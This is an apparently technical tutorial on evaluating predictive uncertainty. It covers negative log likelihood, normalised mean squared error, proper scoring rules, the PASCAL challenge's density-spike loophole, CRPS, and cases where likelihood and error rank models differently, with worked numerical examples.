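# Judging a model's predictive uncertainty: negative log likelihood, error metrics, calibration and standard errors over runs

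## Why a prediction needs a distribution as well as an error score

Predictive uncertainty is the doubt about a model's prediction of an unseen outcome, such as the price of a house or tomorrow's temperature. Statisticians and machine learning researchers judge a predictive model by how close its predictions are to the outcomes and how well its predicted uncertainty matches its errors. They measure both on test data, which they keep out of training, because a flexible model can fit its training data closely and still predict new cases badly.

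A point prediction is a single best guess, while a predictive distribution assigns a probability (or a probability density, if the outcome is continuous) to every value the outcome might take. The distribution's mean is the probability-weighted average of those values, and its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the spread in the same units as the outcome.

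Suppose two regression models, A and B, predict a number, scaled so that its training values have mean 0 and variance 1. For each test case, both models give a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with the same mean, but A's standard deviation is always 0.1 and B's is always 0.35.

| Outcome | Mean given by A and B | Error | Size of error in A's standard deviations | Size of error in B's standard deviations |
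| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Both models have a mean squared error of (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.115. The formula does not include the spread, so adding test cases would never separate them. But an error at least as large as the last one, 0.5, has a probability below one in a million under A's distribution and about 15 in 100 under B's. This difference matters to anyone who has to act on a prediction before the outcome is known. For example, the chance that the first outcome exceeds 1.5 is about 1 in 32,000 under A and about 13 in 100 under B.

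The mean has a special place here because it is the best guess under squared error. For any guess $a$, the expected squared error under the predictive distribution is

$$E[(y-a)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (E[y]-a)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a$ equals the mean, and what remains is the variance. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build a general definition on this fact: uncertainty is the loss one expects from the best available action, given one's beliefs. By that measure A's distributions imply a mean squared error of 0.01 and B's one of 0.1225. The observed figure was 0.115, so B was about right and A was out by a factor of more than eleven.

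The best guess depends on the loss. Under absolute error it is the median, as Rasmussen and Williams (2006) explain in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes. In safety-critical work, an error in one direction may do far more harm than an error in the other, so the best guess can be far from the centre of the distribution. A user who has the whole distribution can compute the best guess for their own loss, which the mean alone does not allow.

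In classification, where the outcome is a category, accuracy takes the place of squared error: it is the share of test cases in which the model's top-ranked class is the right one. Suppose two classifiers pick the same classes on 100 two-class cases and are right on 80. One attaches a probability of 0.99 to every pick, the other 0.80. Their accuracy is identical, but on the 20 misses the first classifier had left a probability of only 0.01 for what happened. (Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies goes by the name of calibration.)

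### Normalised mean squared error

Mean squared error has an awkward unit. Quote house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars and it grows a million times, with no change in the model. Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) removes the unit by dividing by the variance $s^2$ of the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{s^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome of test case $i$, $\hat y_i$ the point prediction and $N$ the number of test cases. A score of 0 means that every prediction was exact. The other landmark comes from a trivial method, which ignores the inputs and always predicts the training mean $\bar y_{\text{train}}$. Its mean squared error on the test set is

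$$s^2_{\text{test}} + (\bar y_{\text{test}}-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2,$$

and dividing by the test variance gives 1 plus a term that is usually tiny. Rasmussen and Williams, who call the score standardized mean squared error, use this divisor for that reason.

With the same divisor, the coefficient of determination is $R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{NMSE}$. On new data it can fall below 0 without limit, which may surprise readers who know it as a share of variance between 0 and 1. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) explains this by treating $R^2$ as a comparison between two models fitted to the same training data, one of which predicts only the training mean. Because that mean is itself an estimate, its expected squared error on a new case is $(n+1)/n$ times the variance of the outcome, where $n$ is the number of training cases. The excess is 5% at 20 cases and 0.1% at 1,000.

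A fitted model can realistically predict worse than the mean. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) derives how much of the outcome's variance the predictors must explain before ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, should beat the mean on held-out cases. With 100 observations, 10 predictors and no observation far from the rest, the threshold is about 12%. With skewed predictors, which leave a few observations far from the rest, the threshold averages about 15%. Below the threshold, errors in the fitted coefficients add more to the prediction error than the predictors remove. Tipton applied the method to a published attempt to predict personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone behaviour in 624 people. Least squares could not be expected to beat the mean on these data, but ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, could.

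Some authors divide by the training variance instead, which can change the conclusion. In the table above, the training variance is 1 and the variance of the four test outcomes is 0.675, so the NMSE of A and B is 0.115 with the training variance and 0.170 with the test variance. Always predicting the training mean would score 1 with the test variance but 0.675 with the training variance, which makes a useless method look mildly informative. The two versions nearly coincide on thousands of test cases from the same source as the training data, but they can differ widely when the test data differ from the training data. For example, if the test outcomes have a variance of only 0.25, a mean squared error of 0.2 gives an NMSE of 0.2 with the training variance and 0.8 with the test variance.

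Dividing by the training variance has the advantage that the divisor stays the same from one test set to the next. Hawinkel and colleagues face the same choice in cross-validation, where the analyst holds out each part of the data in turn. The variance can come from the training part or the held-out part, but the held-out variance is undefined when that part is a single case. An NMSE is hard to interpret unless its authors say which variance they used.

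### Noise in the outcome and limits of knowledge

B's standard deviation of 0.35 could have two quite different causes. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, start from the assumption that each outcome is an unknown function of the inputs plus noise, $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$. If $\hat f$ is the model's estimate of that function, the gap between outcome and prediction splits into

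$$y-\hat f(x) = \varepsilon + [f(x)-\hat f(x)].$$

Uncertainty about the noise $\varepsilon$ is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the bracket, the difference between the true function and the fitted one, is epistemic, meaning it comes from limited knowledge. When the two are independent, their variances add. For example, B's variance of 0.1225 might consist of 0.09 from noise and 0.0325 from uncertainty about the function. More training data could then reduce the standard deviation from 0.35 towards 0.30, but not below it.

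Which part of the uncertainty matters depends on the user. A physicist with a noisy instrument wants to know the function $f$ itself, and so needs an interval for $f$. Someone buying a house pays the outcome $y$, noise included, and so needs an interval for $y$. Test data can check only the interval for $y$, because they contain outcomes but not the true function. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that a method can therefore overstate one component of the uncertainty, understate the other and still get a good total. They recommend testing on simulated data, where the tester knows both the function and the noise.

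The split between signal and noise depends on the model as well as on the world. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a smooth random function and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then fitted models with different fixed assumptions about how quickly the function can vary. When the assumed function varied too quickly, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, because the curve could bend to meet almost every point. When it varied too slowly, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real signal as noise.

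Researchers also disagree about how to classify such a misfit. Sluijterman and colleagues count as epistemic whatever more data *or better models* could remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues count as reducible only the uncertainty that a given model would lose as it received more and more data. By their definition, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship always keeps some irreducible uncertainty, even though the world contains no corresponding noise. They argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for several distinct quantities, and that popular estimates of the reducible part can be highly inaccurate when data are finite. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites further work in which researchers question whether the two can be separated cleanly in very flexible models. The distinction is still useful, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric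 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link its growing importance to practical uses with safety requirements. But separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty deserve more suspicion than their sum, which can at least be checked against outcomes.

### Where predictive distributions come from

Machine learning researchers usually locate epistemic uncertainty in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares their usage with that of physicists. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression model's final output as either an interval or the parameters of a distribution, typically a mean and a standard deviation. Four kinds of model recur in this literature, and they estimate the spread in different ways.

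- A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on the training data gives a mean and a variance at each new input, to which one adds the noise variance.
- A neural network with a learned variance has two outputs, a mean and a variance, and training adjusts both so that the observed outcomes become probable. It can follow noise that changes from input to input, but a single trained network holds only one version of the function and so leaves out epistemic uncertainty.
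- Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at test time, passing the same input through many times and taking the scatter of the results as epistemic uncertainty. The noise variance is a separate setting, which the user has to tune.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts, with their predictive distributions averaged. If each has a learned variance, the variance of the whole is the average of those variances plus the variance of the networks' means.

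For example, if the three networks in an ensemble predict 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, each with variance 0.09, their combined distribution has mean 1.1 and variance 0.117, or a standard deviation of about 0.34. The variance is the sum of the networks' average variance, 0.09, and the variance between their predictions, 0.027.

Some methods yield no predictive distribution. Rasmussen and Williams compared four ways to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 measurements of its position and motion, with 4,449 test cases. The NMSE was 0.011 for a Gaussian process, 0.040 for a locally weighted regression, 0.075 for a plain linear regression and 0.104 for a model built from the physics of rigid bodies. The locally weighted regression and the physics model have no score for the quality of their predictive distributions because neither produced a full distribution.

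Pretrained models for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, already output full predictive distributions, but *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) notes that the prominent benchmarks TabArena and TALENT rank them by root mean squared error or similar scores. The companion paper, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), makes the same criticism of a third benchmark, TabReD. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen, Sinz and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2005 machine learning competition that judged entries on both their point predictions and their probabilities. When Landsgesell and colleagues scored both for recent models on 101 regression datasets, the order of the models changed with the score they used.

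## What negative log likelihood rewards and punishes

Mean squared error ignores the stated spread, so a score for the whole predictive distribution has to start from something else. Negative log likelihood (NLL) starts from the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Over $N$ test cases it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i(y_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the predictive distribution for case $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome. For classes, $p_i(y_i)$ is a probability. For a continuous outcome it is a density, the height of the predicted curve at $y_i$. Some authors drop the minus sign and call the result the test log-likelihood, and others use the name negative log predictive density, or NLPD.

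Both classifiers in the earlier example were right on 80 of 100 cases. The one that always gave its prediction a probability of 0.99 has a negative log likelihood of $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$ on each hit and $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ on each miss, which averages 0.93. The one that always gave 0.80 scores 0.22 and 1.61, which averages 0.50. Despite its 80% accuracy, the first classifier scores worse than a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 every time, which would average $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The regression models A and B, which had the same squared error, score 4.37 and 0.34.

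For discrete outcomes, NLL also has a meaning in terms of storage. With logarithms to base 2 it is the average number of bits needed to record the outcomes with a lossless code built for the model, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out. The second classifier would need 0.72 bits per case. The first would need 1.34, although writing down a two-way outcome with no model at all takes only 1. (In language modelling, people usually quote the exponential of the mean NLL, called perplexity.)

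### Why the true distribution has the best expected score

Suppose that the outcome follows a distribution $p$ over classes $k$, and a forecaster states $q$ instead. The expected NLL splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k + \sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first part is the entropy of $p$, which no forecaster can change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, and it is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\ln t \le t-1$, and sum over the classes with $p_k>0$:

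$$-\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} = \sum_k p_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \le \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}-1\right) = \sum_k q_k - 1 \le 0.$$

Equality holds only when $q_k=p_k$ for every class. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution, which makes NLL a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper because no other distribution achieves the same expected score. The proof for densities is the same, with integrals in place of sums. If the true hit rate is 0.8, the entropy is 0.50 and stating 0.99 adds a divergence of 0.43, which gives the 0.93 above.

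Some sensible-looking scores reward overconfidence. One example is a penalty equal to 1 minus the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If an event happens 80% of the time, a forecaster who reports a probability of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32, while one who reports 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.20.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to proper scoring rules in general. It treats the entropy part as aleatoric uncertainty and links the divergence, the extra loss from not knowing the true distribution, to epistemic uncertainty. In this scheme squared error is also proper, but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score.

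The divergence cannot be computed directly because the true distribution is unknown. But the entropy is the same for two models scored on the same outcomes, so it cancels when their scores are compared. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) show in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that the measured NLL converges to the expected NLL as the test set grows, provided the test cases are independent draws from the source of future cases and the expected score is finite. With a large enough test set, the model with the lower NLL is therefore the one whose predictive distribution is closer to the truth in the Kullback-Leibler sense, even if neither model is correct.

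NLL measures closeness only in a model's predictions, so it can improve while the model's description of the world gets worse. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100 points whose noise grew with the input, then fitted a straight line under the false assumption of constant noise. The exact Bayesian analysis put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then used approximations that deliberately overstated the uncertainty in the slope. This widened the predictions, which happened to compensate for the wrong noise assumption, and the score on 10,000 test points improved. The approximation with the best score put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99. That range includes zero, so a researcher who chose this approximation for its score could no longer rule out that the input had no effect.

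NLL is also *local*, meaning that it depends on the predictive distribution only through the probability or density at the outcome that occurred. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on that density value, a result it credits to Bernardo in 1979. The argument for locality is that a forecaster should be judged on what happened, not on what might have happened. A drawback is that NLL gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. If the classes are cold, mild and hot and the day turns out hot, forecasts of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) both score $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, although the second put most of its probability on mild, the class next to hot.

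### The Gaussian formula

For a Gaussian predictive distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cost of one outcome is

$$-\ln p(y) = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi) + \tfrac12\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The constant, about 0.92, is the same for every model. As the stated variance shrinks, the log-variance term falls and the scaled-error term, which is half the squared error divided by the stated variance, rises.

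If the score were the scaled error alone, a forecaster could bring it down almost to zero by stating an enormous variance. Lecture slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, present the log-variance term as what prevents this hedging. If the score instead added the variance to the plain squared error, anyone could improve their score by stating a variance of zero, as R-universe's *Prediction scores* points out.

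Doubling the last two terms gives the Dawid-Sebastiani score. This score is proper for any forecast distribution with a finite mean and variance, according to scoringrules, so it also works for models that supply only those two numbers.

Now suppose the model states the same $\sigma$ for every case. Averaging over the test set replaces the squared error with the mean squared error, whose root I write as $r$:

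$$\mathrm{NLL}(\sigma) = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi) + \ln\sigma + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The derivative, $1/\sigma - r^2/\sigma^3$, is zero at $\sigma=r$. The best constant spread is therefore the root mean squared error itself, and it scores $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,r^2)$, or $1.42+\ln r$. If the model instead states $\sigma = c\,r$, subtracting the best score leaves the excess cost

$$\ln c + \frac{1}{2c^2} - \frac12.$$

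| Stated spread divided by true root mean squared error ($c$) | Excess NLL |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.92 |

Small mistakes about the spread add little to the negative log likelihood. Near $c=1$ the excess is roughly $(c-1)^2$, so a spread that is 10% off adds about 0.01. Large mistakes add much more when the stated spread is too small than when it is too large. Stating four times the true error adds less than 1, while stating a quarter of it adds more than 6, because the logarithm grows slowly as $c$ rises and $1/c^2$ grows quickly as $c$ falls. The derivation uses only the average squared error, so it holds even if the errors are not Gaussian.

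The following models all predict a target with mean 0 and variance 1, so that NMSE equals the mean squared error.

| Model | NMSE | Stated spread | Log-variance term | Scaled-error term | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, honest | 0.04 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Accurate, underconfident | 0.04 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Less accurate, honest | 0.16 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
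| Always predicts the mean | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Accurate, overconfident | 0.04 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 8.00 | 5.92 |

The overconfident model comes last, far behind a method that ignores its inputs, although its point predictions are as good as any in the table. Compared with the same model with the correct spread, it gains 1.39 on the log-variance term but loses 7.5 on the scaled errors. The accurate model beats the model with four times the squared error as long as its stated spread is between about 0.104, roughly half its true error, and about 0.63, more than three times its true error. Below about 0.082, it loses even to predicting the mean.

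*n-MeRCI* (2019), a paper on measuring uncertainty, objects that scores like NLL depend on the whole predicted distribution and so cannot isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimate. The table confirms this, since an NLL of about 0.3 to 0.5 can come from good predictions with too wide a spread or from worse predictions with the right spread. Reporting NMSE next to NLL removes much of the ambiguity when the spread is constant, because the excess formula then gives the two values of $c$ that fit the pair.

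### Negative values, units and the need for a baseline

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the NLL of a classifier is never below 0. The NLL of a density can be negative, because a density can exceed 1 as long as the area under its curve equals 1. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a peak height of 1.99, so an outcome near the peak has an NLL of about −0.69. If a model predicts a constant standard deviation equal to its root mean squared error, its average NLL is negative when that error is below $1/\sqrt{2\pi e}$, about 0.24. Zero is therefore not a meaningful threshold for the NLL of a density, and a negative value does not prove that the model is good.

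The zero point of the NLL depends on the target's units. Multiplying the target by $a$ stretches the predictive distribution by the same factor, which divides its density by $a$ and raises the NLL of every outcome by $\ln a$. Switching house prices from thousands of dollars to dollars adds $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ to every model's NLL and leaves every NMSE unchanged. The accurate, calibrated model would go from −0.19 to 6.72 and the mean predictor from 1.42 to 8.33, with the gap still 1.61.

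*Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025), for example, divides image pixel values by 256 before fitting a Gaussian likelihood, which requires a correction of $\ln 256$, about 5.55, per pixel. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so negative log likelihoods from two papers that handle this constant differently cannot be meaningfully compared.

A baseline solves the problem of units. Rasmussen and Williams subtract the NLL of a trivial model, a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training targets, and call the result the mean standardised log loss. The $\ln a$ appears in both terms and cancels. Zero now means no better than the trivial model, and lower is better. On the worked examples the accurate honest model scores −1.61, the less accurate one −0.92 and the overconfident one +4.50. When the training and test variances agree and the spread is constant,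 the formula is simply

$$\tfrac12\ln(\mathrm{NMSE}) + \left(\ln c + \frac{1}{2c^2} - \frac12\right),$$

with the accuracy in the first term and the misjudged spread in the second.

On the robot arm data, Rasmussen and Williams reported a standardised log loss of −2.25 for the Gaussian process and −1.29 for linear regression. Their NMSEs were 0.011 and 0.075, so the formula, half the logarithm of the NMSE, gives −2.25 and −1.30. Both models therefore scored almost exactly what they would have with a constant predicted spread that matched their actual errors, and nearly all of the gap between them comes from accuracy.

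Classification scores also need a baseline, because what counts as a good score depends on how common each class is. If 90% of cases belong to one class, a forecaster who always gives that class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 scores 0.33, which would be impressive on a balanced two-class problem.

### The unbounded penalty

An error of $k$ stated standard deviations adds $k^2/2$ to the NLL of a case, so an error of ten standard deviations adds 50 and an error of forty adds 800. In a test set of 1,000 cases, a single error of forty standard deviations raises the mean NLL by 0.8, which is more than the gap between the two calibrated models above. A classifier that gives a probability of 0 to a class that then occurs has an infinite NLL, however well it did on the other 999 cases.

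Programmers often avoid this by setting a floor under the probabilities. But the score then depends on the floor. A miss scores 16.1 with a floor of $10^{-7}$ and 34.5 with a floor of $10^{-15}$.

Whether such severity is a fault depends on who uses the forecasts. Suppose each user acts when the stated probability of an event exceeds their own threshold $c$. Their loss is $c$ if they act needlessly and $1-c$ if they fail to act and the event occurs. Any proper score for a binary outcome is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds, a result scoringrules attributes to Schervish. The logarithmic score gives the threshold $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.001. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, gives every threshold a weight of 2.

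So NLL is useful to people who must act on very small risks. Whether they should take a precaution can depend on whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that barely changes the Brier score. The two scores can therefore disagree about overconfidence. The classifier that stated 0.99 and was right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.196, better than the 0.25 of a coin toss, but its NLL is worse than that of a coin toss.

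In regression, part of the severity comes from the Gaussian shape rather than the logarithm. A Gaussian has extremely thin tails, so it assigns almost no probability to large errors. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. If both have the same scale, an outcome ten units of scale from the centre has a negative log likelihood of 9.1 under the Student t and 50.9 under the Gaussian. At the centre, the Student t value is only 0.06 higher. A modeller who expects occasional outliers can therefore use heavier tails to reduce the penalty for them, while scoring only slightly worse on other outcomes.

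### How the PASCAL challenge exposed a loophole

The penalty has no upper limit, and neither does the reward when the model predicts a density. This became clear in a competition of the European research network PASCAL, described in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*. Researchers had no agreed way to judge predictive uncertainty, and the organisers wanted rival schools of thought to compete on the same data. Twenty groups submitted predictions for two classification and three regression datasets by the December 2004 deadline, and a workshop followed in 2005. For regression, the organisers proposed NMSE and NLPD, which were still commonly used together when *n-MeRCI* appeared fourteen years later.

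Some entries were elaborate. Murray and Snelson, in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Approach to Predictive Uncertainty*, plotted the "stereopsis" data and designed a mixture of neural networks based on what they saw. But entrants could also exploit NLPD when the target took repeated values. Deshpande and colleagues credit the organisers and two entrants, Kohonen and Suomela, with showing that a continuous forecast of discrete data can score arbitrarily well by concentrating its probability in vanishingly small intervals.

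Suppose a target with variance 1 takes 20 equally spaced and equally common values, perhaps because someone rounded it. A forecaster ignores the inputs, puts a spike of width $w$ on each value and gives every spike a probability of 1/20. The density at each outcome is $1/(20w)$, so the NLL is $\ln(20w)$, which is −10.8 for a width of $10^{-6}$ and −24.6 for a width of $10^{-12}$. Both are better than the NLL of every model in the table above that doesn't use this trick, even though the forecast's mean is just the training mean and its NMSE is therefore 1, which makes it useless as a point prediction.

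Spikes can improve the score even when repeats are uncommon. A forecaster could keep half the probability on the accurate honest model, which raises the negative log likelihood by at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per case, and put the other half on the spikes. If only one outcome in ten hits a spike of the narrower width, the average is still about −1.9, compared with −0.19 for the honest model alone.

Properness does not prevent this because the proof assumed that the true distribution had a density with finite entropy, and rounded data have no density. According to *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, their differential entropy is negative infinity, so the expected score has no best value and a narrower spike always improves it. The spikes are in a sense correct, since the outcomes do fall on those exact values. But the score rewards the forecaster for noticing how the data were recorded,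 and a user of the predictions learns nothing from that.

One remedy is to score probabilities instead of densities. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) divides the range of the target into ten bins, computes the probability that the model assigns to each, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability for the bin that contains the outcome. This also puts continuous and discrete models on one scale. A bin's probability cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot go below 0. If each of the 20 values gets its own bin, the spike forecast scores $\ln 20 = 3.00$ and the accurate honest model about 1.56. However, the score depends on the chosen bin width, and wide bins hide differences between good models. Counts need no binning because a model can give a probability for each whole number, and *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*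 (2016) notes that the logarithmic score carries over without difficulty.

Researchers who model images, whose pixels take only the values 0 to 255, usually add noise to the data instead. They add to each value $x$ a random amount $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and score the density at $x+u$. *Flow++* (2019) sets out why this closes the loophole. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

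$$\int_0^1 \ln p(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \ln\int_0^1 p(x+u)\,du = \ln P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the total probability that the model puts between $x$ and $x+1$. As $P(x)$ is at most 1, the expected NLL on the noisy data cannot fall below 0. A narrow spike now does harm, because the noisy outcome nearly always misses it. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes the procedure as standard practice, though it points out a mismatch in diffusion models, an important class of image generators: they train on data with Gaussian noise around each value, while the evaluation uses uniform noise.

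Competitions still use NLL, but seldom on its own. In the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), held at a summer school for doctoral students in August 2026, entrants identified wild animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. The organisers scored entries on NLL, the Brier score and two other measures of the stated confidence, but not on accuracy. The spike trick doesn't work here because the outcomes are species rather than continuous values.

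### The continuous ranked probability score

Kohonen and Suomela, who won the contest on one of the regression datasets, agreed that a scoring rule should be proper but argued, based on the competition, that properness does not guarantee that the best practical method wins. They attributed many of the problems to locality and recommended the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes distance into account.

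If $F(x)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $x$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral asks, for every possible threshold, how good the forecast was at predicting whether the outcome would fall below it, and adds up the Brier scores. The second form says that the score is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, less half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. It needs only samples, which helps with models that can generate outcomes but cannot compute a density. If the forecast is a single number, the second distance is zero and CRPS is the absolute error.

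The Gaussian case follows from the second form. Write $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. The average distance to the outcome is $\sigma[z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)]$. The difference between two draws has variance $2\sigma^2$, so its average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

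For a large error this is close to $|y-\mu|-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so the penalty grows in proportion to the error and not to its square.

If a forecast has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 and the outcome is 2, the NLL of that case is 49.3 and its CRPS is 1.89. If the other 99 cases in the test set are distributed as forecast, this outlier raises the mean NLL from −0.19 to 0.30 and the mean CRPS from 0.113 to 0.131. Reducing the outlier's forecast standard deviation to 0.05 raises its NLL to 798 but its CRPS only to 1.97.

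CRPS also gives almost no reward for narrowing the spikes, because doing so hardly changes the cumulative probabilities. The forecast with 20 spikes scores about 0.58 at either width, compared with 0.11 for the accurate honest model.

But CRPS pays for its tolerance of outliers with a tolerance of overconfidence. Here are the five worked examples again, on the assumption that their errors are Gaussian:

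| Model | NLL | Mean CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, honest | −0.19 | 0.113 |
| Accurate, underconfident | 0.31 | 0.148 |
| Less accurate, honest | 0.50 | 0.226 |
| Always predicts the mean | 1.42 | 0.564 |
| Accurate, overconfident | 5.92 | 0.136 |

The overconfident model moves from last place to second. Even with a predicted spread of zero, it would score 0.160 and still beat the less accurate model whose predicted spread matched its errors. This ranking is reasonable for someone who mainly wants forecasts close to the outcome, but it is dangerous for someone who has to guard against rare large errors, because a spread four times too small barely worsens the score.

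NLL and CRPS also respond differently to a change of scale. Replacing prices by their logarithms changes every model's NLL by the same amount on each case, so the ranking by NLL stays the same, but the ranking by CRPS can change. Suppose a house sells for 100 (in thousands of dollars), and two forecasters give single numbers, 50 and 160. The first is closer in dollars, with an error of 50 against 60, but the second is closer on the logarithmic scale, with an error of 0.47 against 0.69. Anyone who uses CRPS therefore has to choose the scale on which to measure error before scoring the models.

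## Why error and log likelihood can rank models differently

Researchers often pick the model with the lowest NLL and then use its mean as a point forecast. They assume, usually without saying so, that a lower NLL comes with a smaller error. This assumption is safe when both models predict Gaussian distributions with the same constant spread. Their log-variance terms then cancel, so the NLLs differ only through the squared errors and both scores rank the models the same way.

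The link weakens once the spread varies from case to case. Let $f(x)$ be the true mean at input $x$, $m(x)$ the model's mean and $\sigma(x)$ its stated spread. The misplaced mean then adds

$$E\left[\frac{(m(x)-f(x))^2}{2\,\sigma(x)^2}\right]$$

to the expected NLL. *Anchor-MoE* (2025), a paper on probabilistic regression, uses a bound of this kind to justify judging a model trained on NLL by its squared error: if the spread is fixed and stays between two limits, the two measures are equivalent up to constants. But the constants can be large. With spreads between 0.1 and 1, the same miss costs a hundred times more NLL where the spread is 0.1.

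For example, suppose models A and B both predict a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the cases and 1 on the other half. Model A misses the true mean by 0.1 on the low-noise half and is exact on the rest, which adds 0.25 to its average NLL. Model B is exact on the low-noise half and misses by 0.5 on the noisy half, which adds 0.06. Model B therefore has the better NLL, but its average squared error from the true mean is 0.125, 25 times model A's 0.005.

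### Two counterexamples

Deshpande and colleagues constructed two cases in which the model with the better likelihood has the larger error. In the first, they drew 100 inputs at random between −5 and 5 and generated the outcomes from a sine wave, $\sin(2x)$, plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. They fitted two Gaussian processes to these points, each with a different kernel, the function that determines how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are related. One model had a periodic kernel, which suits a wave, but they fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. The other had a squared-exponential kernel, which assumes only that the function is smooth, and they fitted all of its settings, including the noise variance. It missed the wave and predicted values near zero.

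On 10,000 test cases, the periodic model's root mean squared error was 0.355 and the smooth model's was 0.737. The noise alone produces an error of 0.316, so the periodic model's error was close to the lowest possible. But the periodic model's test log likelihood was substantially worse than the smooth model's.

The inflated noise explains the different rankings. The periodic model's predicted standard deviation was at least $\sqrt{1.6}=1.26$, about 3.6 times its actual error. By the excess formula for a constant spread, this raised its negative log likelihood by 0.81. If the smooth model's spread roughly matched its errors, the periodic model's greater accuracy lowered its negative log likelihood by only $\ln(0.737/0.355)=0.73$ relative to the smooth model's.

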